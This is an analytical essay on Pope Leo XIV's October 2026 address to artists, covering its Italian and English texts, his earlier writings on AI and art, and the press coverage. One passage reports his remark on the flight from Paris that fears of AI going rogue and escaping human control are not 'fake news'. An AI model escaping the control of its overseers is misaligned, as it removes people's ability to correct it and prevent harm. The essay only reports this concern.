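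Leo placed the main blame on people rather than machines. People have always wanted the fruits of knowledge without the effort, he wrote, and handing our imagination over to machines would mean "burying the talents we have been given". The phrase refers to Jesus's parable about a servant who is blamed for hiding his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to use. On this view, a person who types a request and takes whatever comes out has wasted a gift, but a person who works hard with the same program might not have. Leo allowed for this second person when he wrote of growing through "the wise use of the powerful tools at our service".

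The argument also has an advantage over the algorithm remark, which better software could make obsolete. Leo wrote that the question is what people can achieve, not what machines can or will be able to do. A program that made superb pictures would give nobody a reason to stop drawing.

The message then turns to what its heading calls "a possible alliance", by which Leo meant an alliance with AI. He wrote that the task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", so that people can take these tools on "as allies". He based this alliance on responsibility, cooperation and education, and listed artists among those who must help build it, along with the technology industry, legislators, academics and journalists. The US bishops' conference headlined its news report *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*, which fits the first half of the message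 better than the second. The later headlines about an alliance "against AI" are hard to reconcile with this proposal, made nine months earlier, unless Leo had changed his mind, and nothing he said in between suggests that he had.

### Paragraph 122 of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Commentators had expected Leo's first major teaching document to deal with AI ever since he explained his choice of name, according to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, a reader's guide to the encyclical. The first chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) covers the Church's social doctrine and its development since Leo XIII, rather than technology. Leo's October phrase "safeguarding what is human" nearly quotes the encyclical's subtitle, which refers to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

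Leo writes about art in paragraph 122 of the encyclical, most of which the Catholic news site Aleteia (2026) printed on the day it came out. He argues that precisely because people experience vulnerability, suffering and failure, they can recognise that every person has a dignity that nobody may violate. They can also sense "a fraternity greater than ourselves" and perceive injustice "as a scandal". He then adds the sentence he drew on in October: "Authentic culture and art preserve this spark, resisting the normalization of evil."

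"This spark" refers to the ability he has just described, to feel related to other people and to be shocked when somebody wrongs them. His three examples fit that reading closely. He takes Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as a desire for unity, which corresponds to the fraternity. He sees Picasso's *Guernica* as a denunciation of dehumanisation, and so of injustice. He treats Steven Spielberg's film *Schindler's List* as a call not to let the past be forgotten, and forgetting is one way in which evil comes to seem normal. He says all three have taken on "an almost prophetic significance".

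The word "spark" may have come from the symphony. In its last movement the choir sings Friedrich Schiller's "Ode to Joy". Schiller opens the poem by calling joy a beautiful *Götterfunken*, a spark of the gods, and soon turns to fraternity, promising that all people will become brothers. Leo doesn't mention Schiller, and the overlap could be a coincidence.

The spark in paragraph 122 is moral. Anyone who has been hurt or has failed at something can have it, and artists help to keep it alive. In his 1999 letter, John Paul II wrote of a different, divine spark to explain how artists can make things.

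None of the three works is church art. Picasso, an atheist who later joined the Communist Party, painted *Guernica* for the Spanish Republic's pavilion at the 1937 Paris exhibition, after German and Italian aircraft had bombed the Basque town of that name. The painting shows screaming people and animals with fragmented bodies. Leo chose it as his example of art that defends human beings, though Paul VI may have had such pictures in mind when he complained in 1964 of art that offended against the human being.

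Of the examples, *Schindler's List* perhaps best supports the claim that art resists evil. The year after its release, Spielberg set up a foundation that later filmed testimony from more than 50,000 Holocaust survivors and witnesses. *Guernica* can evidently still make people uncomfortable. In early 2003, when diplomats were arguing over war in Iraq, UN officials hung a blue curtain over the tapestry copy outside the Security Council chamber, where the diplomats spoke to the press. The officials said the television cameras needed a plainer background.

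The Ninth is a harder case. Wilhelm Furtwängler conducted it in Berlin in April 1942 to celebrate Hitler's birthday, and in 1974 Rhodesia's white minority government used its main tune for the national anthem. Neither audience seems to have been scandalized by the injustice around it. Griffith, whom Leo had quoted to the film-makers, is harder still. His most famous film, *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), presents the Ku Klux Klan as heroes and helped revive the Klan. Spike Lee, who sat in the front row when Leo addressed the film-makers, shows Klansmen cheering at a screening of Griffith's film in *BlacKkKlansman*.

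Leo can answer that he was writing about *authentic* art. But if a work counts as authentic only when it resists evil, his sentence is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about art in general. A more modest reading is that some works keep a willing audience alert to injustice. His wording allows this reading. He writes that the Ninth "can be seen as" a desire for unity and that the works "have taken on" their significance, which suggests that listeners and viewers supplied part of it.

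The passage about the three works contrasts art with indifference to evil, without mentioning machines. In October Leo contrasted the spark with algorithms and called it the spark "of the human", which gives the phrase a new sense. The two contrasts are connected, because if people learn to see one another's dignity by suffering and failing, a program that can do neither has no way to learn it. But as tests of a picture, they can give different results. A skilfully painted propaganda poster fails the test in paragraph 122 because it makes cruelty look normal, although a person painted it. A picture that a war survivor made with an image generator to show what happened to her village might pass.

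### What the encyclical grants to AI and what it denies

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV calls AI a valuable tool, in line with the January message, and does not ask Catholics to avoid it. He also says that AI systems do not understand what they produce. The October address relies on this claim, since a system without understanding could hardly mean anything by a picture.

Signs of the same idea appeared in January, when Leo warned that naive reliance on AI can erode people's ability to "distinguish between syntax and semantics", that is, between arranging symbols correctly and knowing what they mean. The philosopher John Searle made that distinction famous in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, copies out the reply the book prescribes and passes it back, and the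 people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols, which is all a computer program does, is not enough for understanding.

Critics replied that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still not know what a single word meant. Philosophers still disagree, largely over whether understanding is something a system does, in which case good enough performance would be evidence for it, or whether it also requires some experience of the things the symbols stand for. Leo's emphasis on suffering and limits puts him with those who think it requires experience.

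If he is right and an image generator understands nothing, then it is not an artist, but the person using it might still be. A camera understands nothing about the people in front of it, yet few would now deny that photographs can be art, because the photographer understands.

The encyclical therefore supports two attitudes to an AI-made picture. Readers who emphasize that AI is a valuable tool will ask what a person did with it, while those who emphasize that AI lacks understanding will ask what the program contributed and find nothing to admire. Leo mostly took the second approach in the October address.

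### UNESCO and the flight home, September 2026

On 25 September, a week before he met the artists, Leo spoke at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He addressed diplomats, academics and youth delegates, according to *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’* (Arocho Esteves, 2026).

In *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, the Italian text of the speech, Leo XIV (2026) began from John Paul II's June 1980 address to UNESCO, in which John Paul II quoted Thomas Aquinas's phrase *genus humanum arte et ratione vivit* ("the human race lives by art and reason"). From this Leo took a definition of culture as the way of being through which people give meaning to everything they do. The definition is very broad, and so is Aquinas's *ars*, which covers any skilled making, including shoes, altarpieces and,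 arguably, image generators.

Leo then said that AI systems can correlate data but cannot answer questions about the meaning of human life, because that meaning is rooted in personal experience, according to a summary in the Polish Catholic daily Nasz Dziennik, *Pokój wymaga prawdy* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) gave much the same account in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, for the technology site The Next Web. Leo presumably meant that such answers must come from lived experience, which chatbots lack. Taken literally, the claim is false, because any chatbot will write several fluent paragraphs on the meaning of life when asked.

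Together, the two remarks come closer to an argument for the October claim than anything in the earlier texts. If culture consists in giving meaning, and only someone with experience of life can give it, then a program contributes to culture only as a person's instrument, and its output differs in kind from a work of art. A critic could agree that culture consists in giving meaning and still ask why a picture's meaning has to come from whatever generated it, rather than from the person who requested it, chose it or hung it on a wall.

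Leo also saw a paradox in a world that credits computers with "intelligence" while judging people's worth by their efficiency. This part of the speech was more about the sick, the weak and the old than about artists, though an illustrator replaced by a cheaper program might have the same complaint.

Later in the speech he contrasted the biblical stories of Babel, which stood for unity imposed by the powerful, and Pentecost, which stood for unity that leaves people's differences intact. Paul VI had used Babel in his 1964 homily to describe modern artists whom nobody could understand. Leo used it to warn against enforced sameness, a concern close to Francis's worry about a globalisation that standardises everything and to Leo's own remark about algorithms that repeat what works. According to Euronews' *Pope* (2026), he also said that AI must not "become an instrument of domination and injustice".

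Leo made his best-known comment on AI that month on 28 September, three days after the UNESCO speech, on the plane back to Rome. He told reporters that the concerns of many AI specialists "should be taken seriously" and that he did not think they were "fake news, as some have said". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026), a Reuters report, described this as an apparent rebuke of President Trump, who had dismissed such fears at the United Nations the week before. Leo also criticised technology executives who wanted no guardrails. *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back".

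The specialists were concerned about AI that goes rogue, as ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) put it, not about painting or film. Leo's view that AI systems understand nothing is compatible with his worry that they might escape human control, because a system can do great damage without understanding what it is doing, as a virus does. Neither view depends on whether a machine can make art. But four days after the flight, many people who read about his speech to the artists would have had the remark about catastrophe fresh in their minds.

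## The address of 2 October 2026, passage by passage

Leo XIV's speech to the artists is a little over 700 words long in English. Only three sentences, about three quarters of the way through, are about AI. Before them he talked about a prison, listening, restless hearts and search engines, and gave most of his reasons for wanting an alliance.

### The meeting

About thirty artists and curators came to the Apostolic Palace, according to Giuliano. They had contributed to the Vatican's pavilions at the Venice Biennale and to other projects of the Dicastery for Culture and Education. In *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI*, an article for the art magazine Hyperallergic, Lee (2026) writes that "several" of them had worked on the pavilion in recent years, so the rest had presumably worked on the other projects. The audience was much smaller than those Benedict XVI and Francis had addressed in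 the Sistine Chapel, and probably more receptive, because these people had already agreed to work with the Church.

The Holy See Press Office's bulletin lists no guests and prints only the pope's speech. One guest was Cristiana Perrella, artistic director of MACRO, a contemporary art museum in Rome that had hosted the presentation of the 2026 pavilion's catalogue the day before the audience. Zazoom's *Perrella* (2026) summarises her interview with Vatican News, in which she said that the art world and the Church had been talking more, and more openly, in recent years. She took the pope's words as confirmation of this.

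Leo greeted "Your Eminence" and "Your Excellencies", so a cardinal was present, along with bishops or ambassadors. The cardinal was presumably José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the dicastery.

### Thanks, a prison and an antenna

Leo began by thanking his guests for their work and for trusting the Church enough to walk alongside it on "new paths". So when he later spoke of renewing an alliance, he was talking to people who already had one, at least in practice.

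Leo XIV's example of a new path was the 2024 pavilion in the women's prison on the Venetian island of Giudecca. The official texts differ on what he said about it. In the Italian text, he says that the aim was to let the prison, "con la sua verità spesso rimossa" (with its often suppressed truth), teach something to art and to everyone. In the English text, the prisoners "teach something about art and to us", which is barely grammatical and makes art the subject of the lesson instead of its recipient. The Italian is more reliable, since Leo presumably spoke in Italian, the usual language of such audiences. The Spanish translation in InfoVaticana's *El Papa pide una alianza entre la Iglesia y los artistas* (2026), made from the Italian, also says that the prison teaches something to art.

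Leo then quoted what he had said at Lourdes five days earlier, that a human being is "worthy" simply by existing and being destined for eternity. He added that a person is always greater than his or her fragility and mistakes. In a prison, this means that a crime doesn't cancel anyone's dignity. The passage may also have prepared for his later claim about machines, though Leo didn't draw the connection. He puts what a person is before what that person does well or badly, just as he later puts what a picture is before how it looks.

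He then drew on the motto of the 2026 pavilion, "The Ear is the Eye of the Soul", inspired by Hildegard of Bingen, a twelfth-century German abbess and composer. He said art is like an antenna that picks up the great questions of the human heart, which are sometimes a cry and more often a whisper, and makes them "audible, visible and shareable". He presumably meant only that artists are sensitive to faint signals. The comparison is a little awkward, though, because he goes on to contrast art with machines, and an antenna is a device that understands nothing of what it receives.

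Leo explained where those questions come from by drawing on Augustine, the North African bishop whose rule Leo's religious order follows. Augustine wrote at the start of his *Confessions*, around the year 400, that God has made us for himself and that our heart is restless until it rests in him. Leo mentioned this restlessness without saying that it ends in God. He called it a search for truth and said that it animates authentic art, a description that an atheist painter could accept.

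From this he concluded that the Church has never regarded art as an accessory, or as "merely decorative" in the English version. "Never" is too strong, since Paul VI admitted in 1964 that the Church had used cheap colour prints. The next sentence is probably the most important in the first half of the speech. In Italian, Leo calls art a fundamental "luogo di ascolto", a place of listening, where the Church can let itself be taught about people's aspirations and wounds and their thirst for beauty, justice and peace. The English translator wrote that art "nurtures the fundamental posture of listening", which makes it sound like an exercise for improving one's attention. The Italian is more surprising because it means the Church can learn from art, just as art could learn from the prison.

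### Search engines and flattening

Leo then turned to technology, which he had not mentioned before except for the antenna. He said that search engines offer thousands of answers in an instant, but they "merely return what already exists" and tend to give people what they already want.

This describes a traditional search engine fairly well. The engine prepares an index in advance, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the web pages containing each word. When somebody types "Giudecca prison", the engine finds the pages listed under both words and ranks them, often using records of what earlier users clicked on. It cannot return a page that nobody has written, and it may rank a page lower if few people choose it.

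Leo called art "a different kind of 'search engine'", one that works by inquiry instead of indexing. It goes beyond the mere sum of the facts, he said, and keeps looking for what connects them. The Italian word for this connection is *trama*, which means both the weft of a cloth and the plot of a story. Since the meeting was titled "Weaving Together", the choice of word was probably deliberate. The English "thread" keeps the reference to cloth but not the one to plot. A search for the Giudecca prison will turn up its address and history, for example, but an artist who spends months there might come to ask why the neighbours avoid looking at it.

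In the same passage Leo says in Italian that the danger "non è più soltanto la censura, ma l'appiattimento" (is no longer only censorship, but flattening). The English version has "not only censorship but also homogenization", which omits the suggestion that times have changed. "Homogenization" also conveys only part of *appiattimento*, which implies a loss of depth as well as sameness, and three sentences later Leo describes art as digging deeper. InfoVaticana translated the word literally into Spanish as "aplanamiento". Vatican News used "uniformización" in its own Spanish report, which appears in El Pregonero's *El arte custodia “la chispa de lo humano”, dice papa León XIV* (2026) and, nearly word for word, in El Catolicismo's *El Papa a los artistas*.

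Leo made the same contrast with sound. Besides imposed silence, he said, there is now "the noise that makes it impossible to listen". A censor can forbid a song, but a song can also go unheard because a hundred thousand others came out the same day. Noise matters here because Leo had just called art a place of listening, and people can't learn from the whisper if they can't hear it.

Leo had not yet mentioned AI when he connected the danger with "the age of technology and consumerism". Lee reads AI into the passage when she writes of threats of censorship and homogenisation "under AI". This is easy to do, since image generators greatly increase the number of pictures in circulation.

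Leo ended the passage by praising his guests' art as "a form of cultural and spiritual regeneration" when it resists flattening, makes people stop before something they can't consume and, in the Italian, "rallenta lo sguardo" (slows the gaze). The English translation has "draws our gaze", which is nearly the opposite of what Leo meant, because any advertisement tries to draw the gaze. In November 2025 he had asked film-makers to defend slowness, among other things. A painter who turns out whatever sells would not meet Leo's conditions, even though a person made the pictures.

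### "The Church needs you"

Leo next quoted Paul VI, who said in 1964 that the Church needs artists because they are masters at making the invisible world accessible. The quotation fits loosely with the preceding passage, where Leo said that the Church goes to art to listen, because Paul VI wanted artists to help the Church speak. The Church could need them for both, but Leo didn't say how the two needs are related.

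He then repeated Paul VI's appeal in his own name and gave another reason for it. He said the Church especially needs artists in the age of AI because it has become urgent to distinguish human art from what machines produce.

He didn't explain how artists would help with that. A trained eye may not be enough, because he says in the next sentence that the difference is ontological "even before" it is aesthetic, and a difference of that sort may not be visible. Artists could testify to how they made their own work, or they could go on making art that shows what people are capable of. A third possibility comes from Perrella's interview, in which she said that doubt and error distinguish works of art from technology and counted fragility among the properly human traits. Image generators make errors too, so she probably meant what people do with theirs. A painter can notice a slip, worry about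 it for a week and decide to keep it. But this is Perrella's idea, and Leo had mentioned fragility and mistakes only when speaking about prisoners.

Leo's claim about machines depends partly on the search-engine passage. His complaint that search engines only return what exists doesn't apply directly to image generators, which produce new pictures. He addressed this difference by describing those pictures as the result of statistical calculation "a partire da milioni di immagini altrui" (starting from millions of other people's images). On this description, even a new picture is made from existing material. The Italian phrase can also mean "based on", but it suggests a collage slightly less than the English does.

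Leo spoke only of images, though he had just praised a pavilion about hearing, for which Patti Smith made a sound installation, according to Lee. Leo would presumably say the same of generated songs, since he also complained about machine-made music and texts in his January 2026 message.

Leo next says that algorithms lack "la scintilla dell'umano", the spark of the human. In a separate sentence, quoted from his encyclical, he says that authentic culture and art guard this spark. The Italian verb is *custodire*, to guard or look after, and he uses it twice more. The alliance is "per custodire l'umano", and in the closing paragraph he hopes that the Church and artists can together "custodire la magnifica umanità" entrusted to them. The repetition makes it easier to follow his reasoning that authentic art already looks after something human and the Church wants to help. The English translation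 uses "preserve" the first time and "safeguard" the other two. It also translates "magnifica umanità" as "the grandeur of humanity", so English readers can't see the allusion to the encyclical's Italian title, *Magnifica umanità*.

Leo introduced the alliance with "for all these reasons", which most naturally refers to everything he had said about listening, restlessness and flattening, as well as the claim about AI. Most of the speech doesn't depend on AI, so he could have given that part in 2010 and the alliance would still have had a purpose.

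He supported it with a line from his September speech at UNESCO. In the English version, he says it is impossible to promote education, science and culture without "improving the lives of men and women who are engaged in these activities". This sounds like a remark about working conditions, and an illustrators' union could quote it. The Italian version is "senza promuovere la vita dell'uomo e della donna, che ne sono protagonisti", or "without promoting the life of man and woman, who are the protagonists of these things". That is about human beings in general, whose lives culture is supposed to serve, so it would be much less useful to a union.

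### The post on X

The English version of the X post differs slightly from the official English text of the speech. The table shows both beside the Italian, using the parts of the post that Scribner quotes.

| Italian speech | English speech | X post |
|---|---|---|
| "diventa urgente distinguere l'arte umana" | "we urgently need to distinguish human art" | "it is becoming urgent to distinguish human art" |
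| "una differenza ontologica, prima ancora che estetica" | "an ontological difference — even before an aesthetic one" | "an ontological difference, even before an aesthetic one" |
| "la scintilla dell'umano" | "the spark of the human" | "the spark of humanity" |
| "un'alleanza per custodire l'umano" | "an alliance for safeguarding what is human" | "an alliance with artists and cultural institutions to safeguard our humanity" |

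In the first row, the post is closer to the Italian than the official English text is. But the sentence about the ontological difference is the same in the two English versions, apart from punctuation. Perhaps both came from one draft translation that different people then edited.

The small change from "the human" to "humanity" makes the sentence more ambiguous. "The spark of the human" is stiff English for whatever makes somebody human. "Humanity" can mean that, or humankind, or kindness. InternetUA's *Папа Римський не оцінив. Лев XIV знову розкритикував творчість штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch report on the post, translates "humanity" as *liudianist*, a word for humaneness. That is closer to the encyclical, where the spark is a moral sense, than to the speech.

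"Our humanity" has a slightly different tone from "what is human", too. It sounds more like something that an opponent might take away.

The larger difference is in the claim's context. Everything Scribner quotes from the post comes from the last quarter of the speech, and InternetUA quotes the same sentences about machines. Neither quotes anything from the post about prisoners, listening, restlessness or search engines, or the line from the encyclical about what authentic art preserves. People who learned of the speech from these reports were told what algorithms lack, but little about what Leo thinks art does or why the Church would want to learn from it. With so little context, they could easily take "an alliance with artists" to mean an alliance against something.

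The wording of the line about the spark is a rough clue to which text a journalist used. The headline of Tom's Guide's *'Algorithms lack the spark of humanity'* uses the post's version, while Lee quotes the speech. Catholic Culture's short news item *Pope Leo* follows Leo's order, with the passage about inquiry before the claim about machines. The Spanish Vatican News report puts the spark first, the search engines later and the place of listening last, so even readers of the Vatican's own news service got the argument roughly backwards.

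### What Leo left out

Leo did not ban anything or set rules for church commissions, though a bishop considering an AI-generated altarpiece could probably infer Leo's view of it from the speech. He also did not call for regulation, although four days earlier he had criticised technology executives who wanted no guardrails.

He also announced no funding, prize or new commission, and set no date for another meeting. The alliance has no terms that either side could break, which may suit a speech of welcome but leaves the artists with little to hold the Church to.

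Leo came closest to discussing copyright in the phrase about other people's images. He did not say that anyone had taken the images without permission, and he did not call for consent or payment, though an illustrator might hear a complaint in *altrui*, which means "belonging to others". He also did not repeat his January demand that media companies label AI-generated content.

Other omissions made the speech friendlier to artists. Unlike Paul VI and Benedict XVI, Leo did not complain about contemporary art, and he did not ask for religious subjects. He also said nothing about the good uses of AI, and was less positive about it than in January and in the encyclical, where he had called it a valuable tool.

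The pope also did not mention artists who use AI. It is therefore unclear from the address which side of his comparison would include, for example, an artist who trained a model on her own drawings.

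## How the press and artists' organisations received the address

Most outlets that covered the address repeated Leo XIV's claim about art and machines without challenging it. They differed much more over what he wanted. Axios said in its headline that he was looking for allies against AI, while Catholic Culture reported that the Church needs artists and did not use the word "alliance". Much of the difference comes from whether reporters used the speech or the X post.

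### The post, the speech and what came first

General news and technology reporters tended to use the post, while the art magazine Hyperallergic and the Catholic outlets used the speech. Scribner quoted the post for Axios, and, judging by a retelling on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, TechCrunch covered it too. Tom's Guide quoted it in its headline and subtitle. *Le pape Léon XIV met un stop net à l’art* (2026), from the technology pages of the French news site 24matins, doesn't mention that the pope had met artists that day.

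| Report | Kind of outlet | Text | Opened with | Attitude to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribner, Axios, 2 October | General news | X post | An alliance to protect human creativity | Reported it |
| Tom's Guide, 2 October | Technology | X post | Praise for Leo's choices on AI | Endorsed it |
| 24matins, 3 October | General news, technology pages | X post | A debate turning political and spiritual | Reported it with some sympathy |
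| Lee, Hyperallergic, 5 October | Art | Speech | Patti Smith's sound installation in Venice | Reported it with some sympathy |
| Catholic Culture, 3 October | Catholic | Speech | The Church's esteem for artists | Reported it |
| El Catolicismo, 2 October | Catholic | Speech, through Vatican News | The wish to renew an alliance | Reported it |
| InfoVaticana, 2 October | Catholic | Speech, with a full translation | The alliance "para custodiar lo humano" (to safeguard what is human) | Reported it |

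Some reporters probably used the post because it was short, in English and from the pope's own account. Haste doesn't fully explain their choice, because the full speech was already online. InfoVaticana last updated its article, which includes the whole speech in Spanish and a link to the Vatican's Italian text, at 14:42 Rome time, eight minutes before Axios published Scribner's article. If Vatican staff still prepare these posts for the pope to approve, they chose to put the sentences about machines in front of the largest audience and share responsibility for how reporters interpreted them.

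Reporters who had only a few sentences from a post added material from elsewhere. Scribner added the encyclical's call to "disarm" AI, the commission on AI that Leo set up in May, his September warning about a "paradise of machines" taking over daily life, and Pope Francis's fear that AI would reduce people to data points. These are relevant to Leo's views on AI, but they aren't about art. *No eres tú* (Miranda, 2026), on the Spanish-language technology site Hipertextual, added ethical risks, military risks and risks to jobs, which Leo didn't mention to the artists either. Someone who reads three sentences about pictures and then several about domination and war will probably take the pictures for another item on a list of dangers. Catholic Culture, by contrast, had too much material, so it quoted the speech and almost nothing else.

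Two of the reports based on the post also mentioned a New York Times article on Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They apparently meant the same article, but their summaries have little in common. According to Scribner, Anthropic had been conferring with religious scholars to give Claude religious morals. According to 24matins, the company had tried to persuade the Vatican to revise its position on non-human consciousness, without much success so far.

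The French site 24matins went further, claiming in the key points above its article that the Vatican is maintaining its line on human and machine art "malgré les pressions des entreprises d'IA" (despite pressure from AI companies). The article itself names one company, and the pressure it describes concerned AI consciousness. The subjects are related, because an AI system with experiences of its own would be a harder case for Leo's position on art. But he didn't mention consciousness in the speech, and 24matins offers no evidence that anybody lobbied him about art.

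Among the Catholic outlets, Catholic Culture made the most unusual selection. It opened with the last paragraph of the speech, in which Leo assures artists of the Church's "esteem, gratitude and hope", then covered the passages on inquiry and the ontological difference. It left out the alliance and the spark, the phrases most popular with headline writers elsewhere. It also linked to Vatican News's English report, titled "Pope Leo: the Church needs artists". Outside the Catholic press, the Christian magazine RELEVANT also used the line that the Church needs artists in its headline (RELEVANT's *Pope Leo XIV to Artists* (2026)). The Brazilian magazine ISTOÉ made much the same point in its summary, but its *Papa defende arte humana diante do avanço da inteligência artificial* (2026) says the Church needs artists to face the challenges of AI. It omits the need for artists in preaching, which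 Leo had just quoted from Paul VI.

Several papers carried Vatican News's Spanish report with small changes, so the Catholic coverage is less varied than a list of titles suggests. El Pregonero, a Catholic paper in Washington, begins with Leo's description of art as "una forma de regeneración cultural y espiritual" (a form of cultural and spiritual regeneration) and mentions the alliance in the second paragraph. El Catolicismo, the paper of the archdiocese of Bogotá, begins with that second paragraph, so its version is more about AI from the first sentence. Presumably one of the papers added or cut an opening.

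Even a report from the Vatican's own news service was not entirely accurate. In El Catolicismo's version, Leo thanks the dicastery along with the artists, but he thanked only his guests. A subheading calls uniformity "el verdadero peligro" (the true danger), which implies that censorship no longer is one, whereas Leo's point was that censorship is no longer the only danger.

### Headlines and what Leo said

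Axios used two headlines. In the one above the article, Leo XIV calls on the Church to ally with artists "against AI", and in the one that appears when people share the link, he wants them to "fight back". Neither phrase comes from the speech or from the parts of the post that Scribner quotes. Still, people don't usually safeguard something unless it is under threat, so it was reasonable to ask what the threat was. Leo's own answer was homogenisation and noise, in an "age of technology and consumerism". That would include much advertising and many films and paintings made by people.

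Scribner's article is more careful than its headlines. Scribner wrote that Leo wanted an alliance "to protect human creativity during an era of AI-generated content" and noted that Leo had acknowledged the technology's possible benefits. But Scribner wrote of a plan to "form" the alliance, while Leo spoke of renewing it, and leaving out the renewal makes the alliance look like a response to AI alone.

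Tom's Guide, a site that mostly reviews phones and laptops, announced in a headline that Leo "continues his anti-AI stance". "Anti-AI" is wrong, because Leo had called AI a valuable tool in the encyclical. The same headline puts quotation marks around "art" when referring to AI-generated art. This fits Leo's view, since he contrasted "art" with "what a machine can generate", which implies that the second isn't art. The article opens with a joke about Leo's baseball team, the Chicago White Sox, and calls his choices on AI "strong, welcome", the clearest endorsement in the coverage of the first days.

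Leo said he wanted to safeguard what is human, and he counted on art to help with that, but several outlets presented art itself as what needed protecting. Lee's article is headlined "Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI". Sosa (2026), in *Papa León XIV pide proteger el arte humano frente a la IA* for the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reported that he asked people to protect human art. The Protestant magazine WORLD, in *Pope calls for unity between church, artists amid AI surge* (2026), reported that he wanted to safeguard "art's humanity". If art is in danger, the obvious remedies are quotas, grants and copyright law, and a reader might wonder why the pope proposed none of them. They make less sense as a response to the danger he described, which was that people no longer listen or stop to look.

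Lee read AI into the passage on homogenisation and also called censorship a "rising" threat, though Leo described it as the older danger. Her article is the only one in the table that starts from a work of art. She describes Smith's installation for the Vatican's pavilion as a reminder that people's own intellect, "not an artificially generated one", matters most for their spiritual life. This is Lee's interpretation, and it ties the pavilion more closely to AI than Leo did when he praised its motto.

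Other outlets turned the claim into a matter of taste. In Miranda's headline, the pope shares readers' dislike of AI images, and in *El Papa León XIV también está harto de las imágenes IA* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, he is fed up with them too. These friendly headlines make Leo sound like anyone tired of seeing fake photographs. But he gave no opinion on how AI pictures look, and his ontological claim doesn't depend on it. Unlike the Spanish sites, 24matins got this right, explaining that he was talking about a difference in nature and not "une simple querelle de style ou de goût" (a mere quarrel over style or taste). However, its headline, in which he puts a "stop net" (a dead stop) to AI-generated art, overstates his power, since he can't stop people outside the Church from making it.

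Headlines also differed on who was supposed to act. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Pope Leo urges church to draw line between art, AI* (2026), the Church has to draw the line, while in RELEVANT's headline Leo draws it himself. Qué! wrote that he "anuncia" (announces) an alliance, which implied that it had already been agreed. Leo said that the Church wishes to renew an alliance and that "we" urgently need to distinguish human art from machine output. He did not say who "we" are, so reporters supplied their own interpretations.

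The Colombian magazine Semana gave its report a clickbait headline. *Papa León XIV advierte que hay algo que ya no puede esperar* (2026) translates as "Pope Leo XIV warns that there is something that can no longer wait". The headline adds "Es urgente" ("It is urgent"), but readers have to click to find out what is urgent. On 30 September, two days before the audience, El Catolicismo had reported that the age of "clickbait" was the theme of the Church's World Communications Day for 2027.

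### Artists, their organisations and Gary Marcus

The first reports feature very few artists. Scribner, 24matins, Catholic Culture and El Catolicismo quote only the pope. El Pregonero illustrated its report with a photograph of the living Peruvian painter Juan Landeo Mendoza in front of his pictures at an exhibition in Genoa, but the caption does not connect him with the audience. The lead photographs in the Axios and Hyperallergic articles show Leo praying.

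The Human Artistry Campaign (a coalition of creative-industry groups), the Concept Art Association, the unions for illustrators, writers, actors and musicians, and the associations of Catholic artists do not appear to have commented publicly on the address.

Cristiana Perrella, one of the guests, welcomed the pope's words. But she runs a museum and was talking to the Vatican's own news service, so her interview is weak evidence of what artists in general thought. None of the artists who attended seems to have described the meeting publicly in the first days after it. Giuliano's critical essay for e-flux came out a month later.

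The best-known critic of the AI industry to repost the pope's message was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that language models don't understand what they produce. A repost doesn't necessarily mean agreement, but the two men have some common ground. Leo also denies that AI systems understand, and Marcus has taken an interest in the "images created by others" on which image generators depend. In January 2024 he and the film artist Reid Southen published examples of near copies of film stills produced by the image generator Midjourney, sometimes from requests that didn't name the film.

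Those examples support what Leo said about where AI pictures come from, but they don't show that the pictures differ in kind from art, because a human copyist can reproduce a film still too. Marcus's complaint was largely about copyright, which Leo left out, so it would be rash to count the repost as support for the pope's account of art. Sarp Kerem Yavuz, an artist who works with AI, and Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, responded to that account directly.

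## The claim that art and machine output differ in kind, and the replies of AI artists

Leo XIV made his claim about machine-made pictures in three sentences and gave hardly any argument for it, so anyone who wants to test it has to piece the argument together from the speech and his earlier texts. Schrader (2026), in *Pope Leo builds Church’s case that an A.I. output is not art*, did part of this work for the art news site Urgent Matter by tracing the remark back through the encyclical and the January message. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

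1. A machine makes a picture by statistical calculation from pictures that other people made.
2. Algorithms lack the spark of the human.
3. Authentic art preserves that spark.
4. So what a machine generates is not authentic art, however much it looks like it.

The step about statistical calculation is a technical claim that an engineer can check, and it is roughly right for image generators. The two steps about the spark are philosophical or theological, and nobody could confirm or refute them just by inspecting the software.

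Leo's argument depends almost entirely on the spark. If he had left out the technical step, the conclusion would still follow from the other two. On its own, the technical step proves nothing about art, because people have made art in a way that fits the description. In 2004 the American artist Jason Salavon, whose work is in museum collections, used a computer to average a hundred photographs each of newlyweds, children with Santa Claus and other stock occasions. Each result is a blur in which a couple or a red suit is just visible. Salavon's calculation was far simpler than an image generator's, but it was statistical and used other people's images.

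### What the spark might be

In the encyclical passage Schrader quotes, Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know "from within" what love, work or friendship mean. This suggests a philosophical reading that an atheist could accept, in which a picture is art when someone who has lived a life means something by it. But John Paul II wrote in 1999 that God hands on a spark of divine wisdom to the artist. If Leo has something similar in mind, his premise is theological and will mostly persuade people who already believe it.

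The two readings also have different consequences for future machines. If art depends on experience, a machine that came to have experiences might one day make it. If God has to give the spark, experience might not be enough. Leo hasn't said which he means, though the reasons he gives are mostly about experience.

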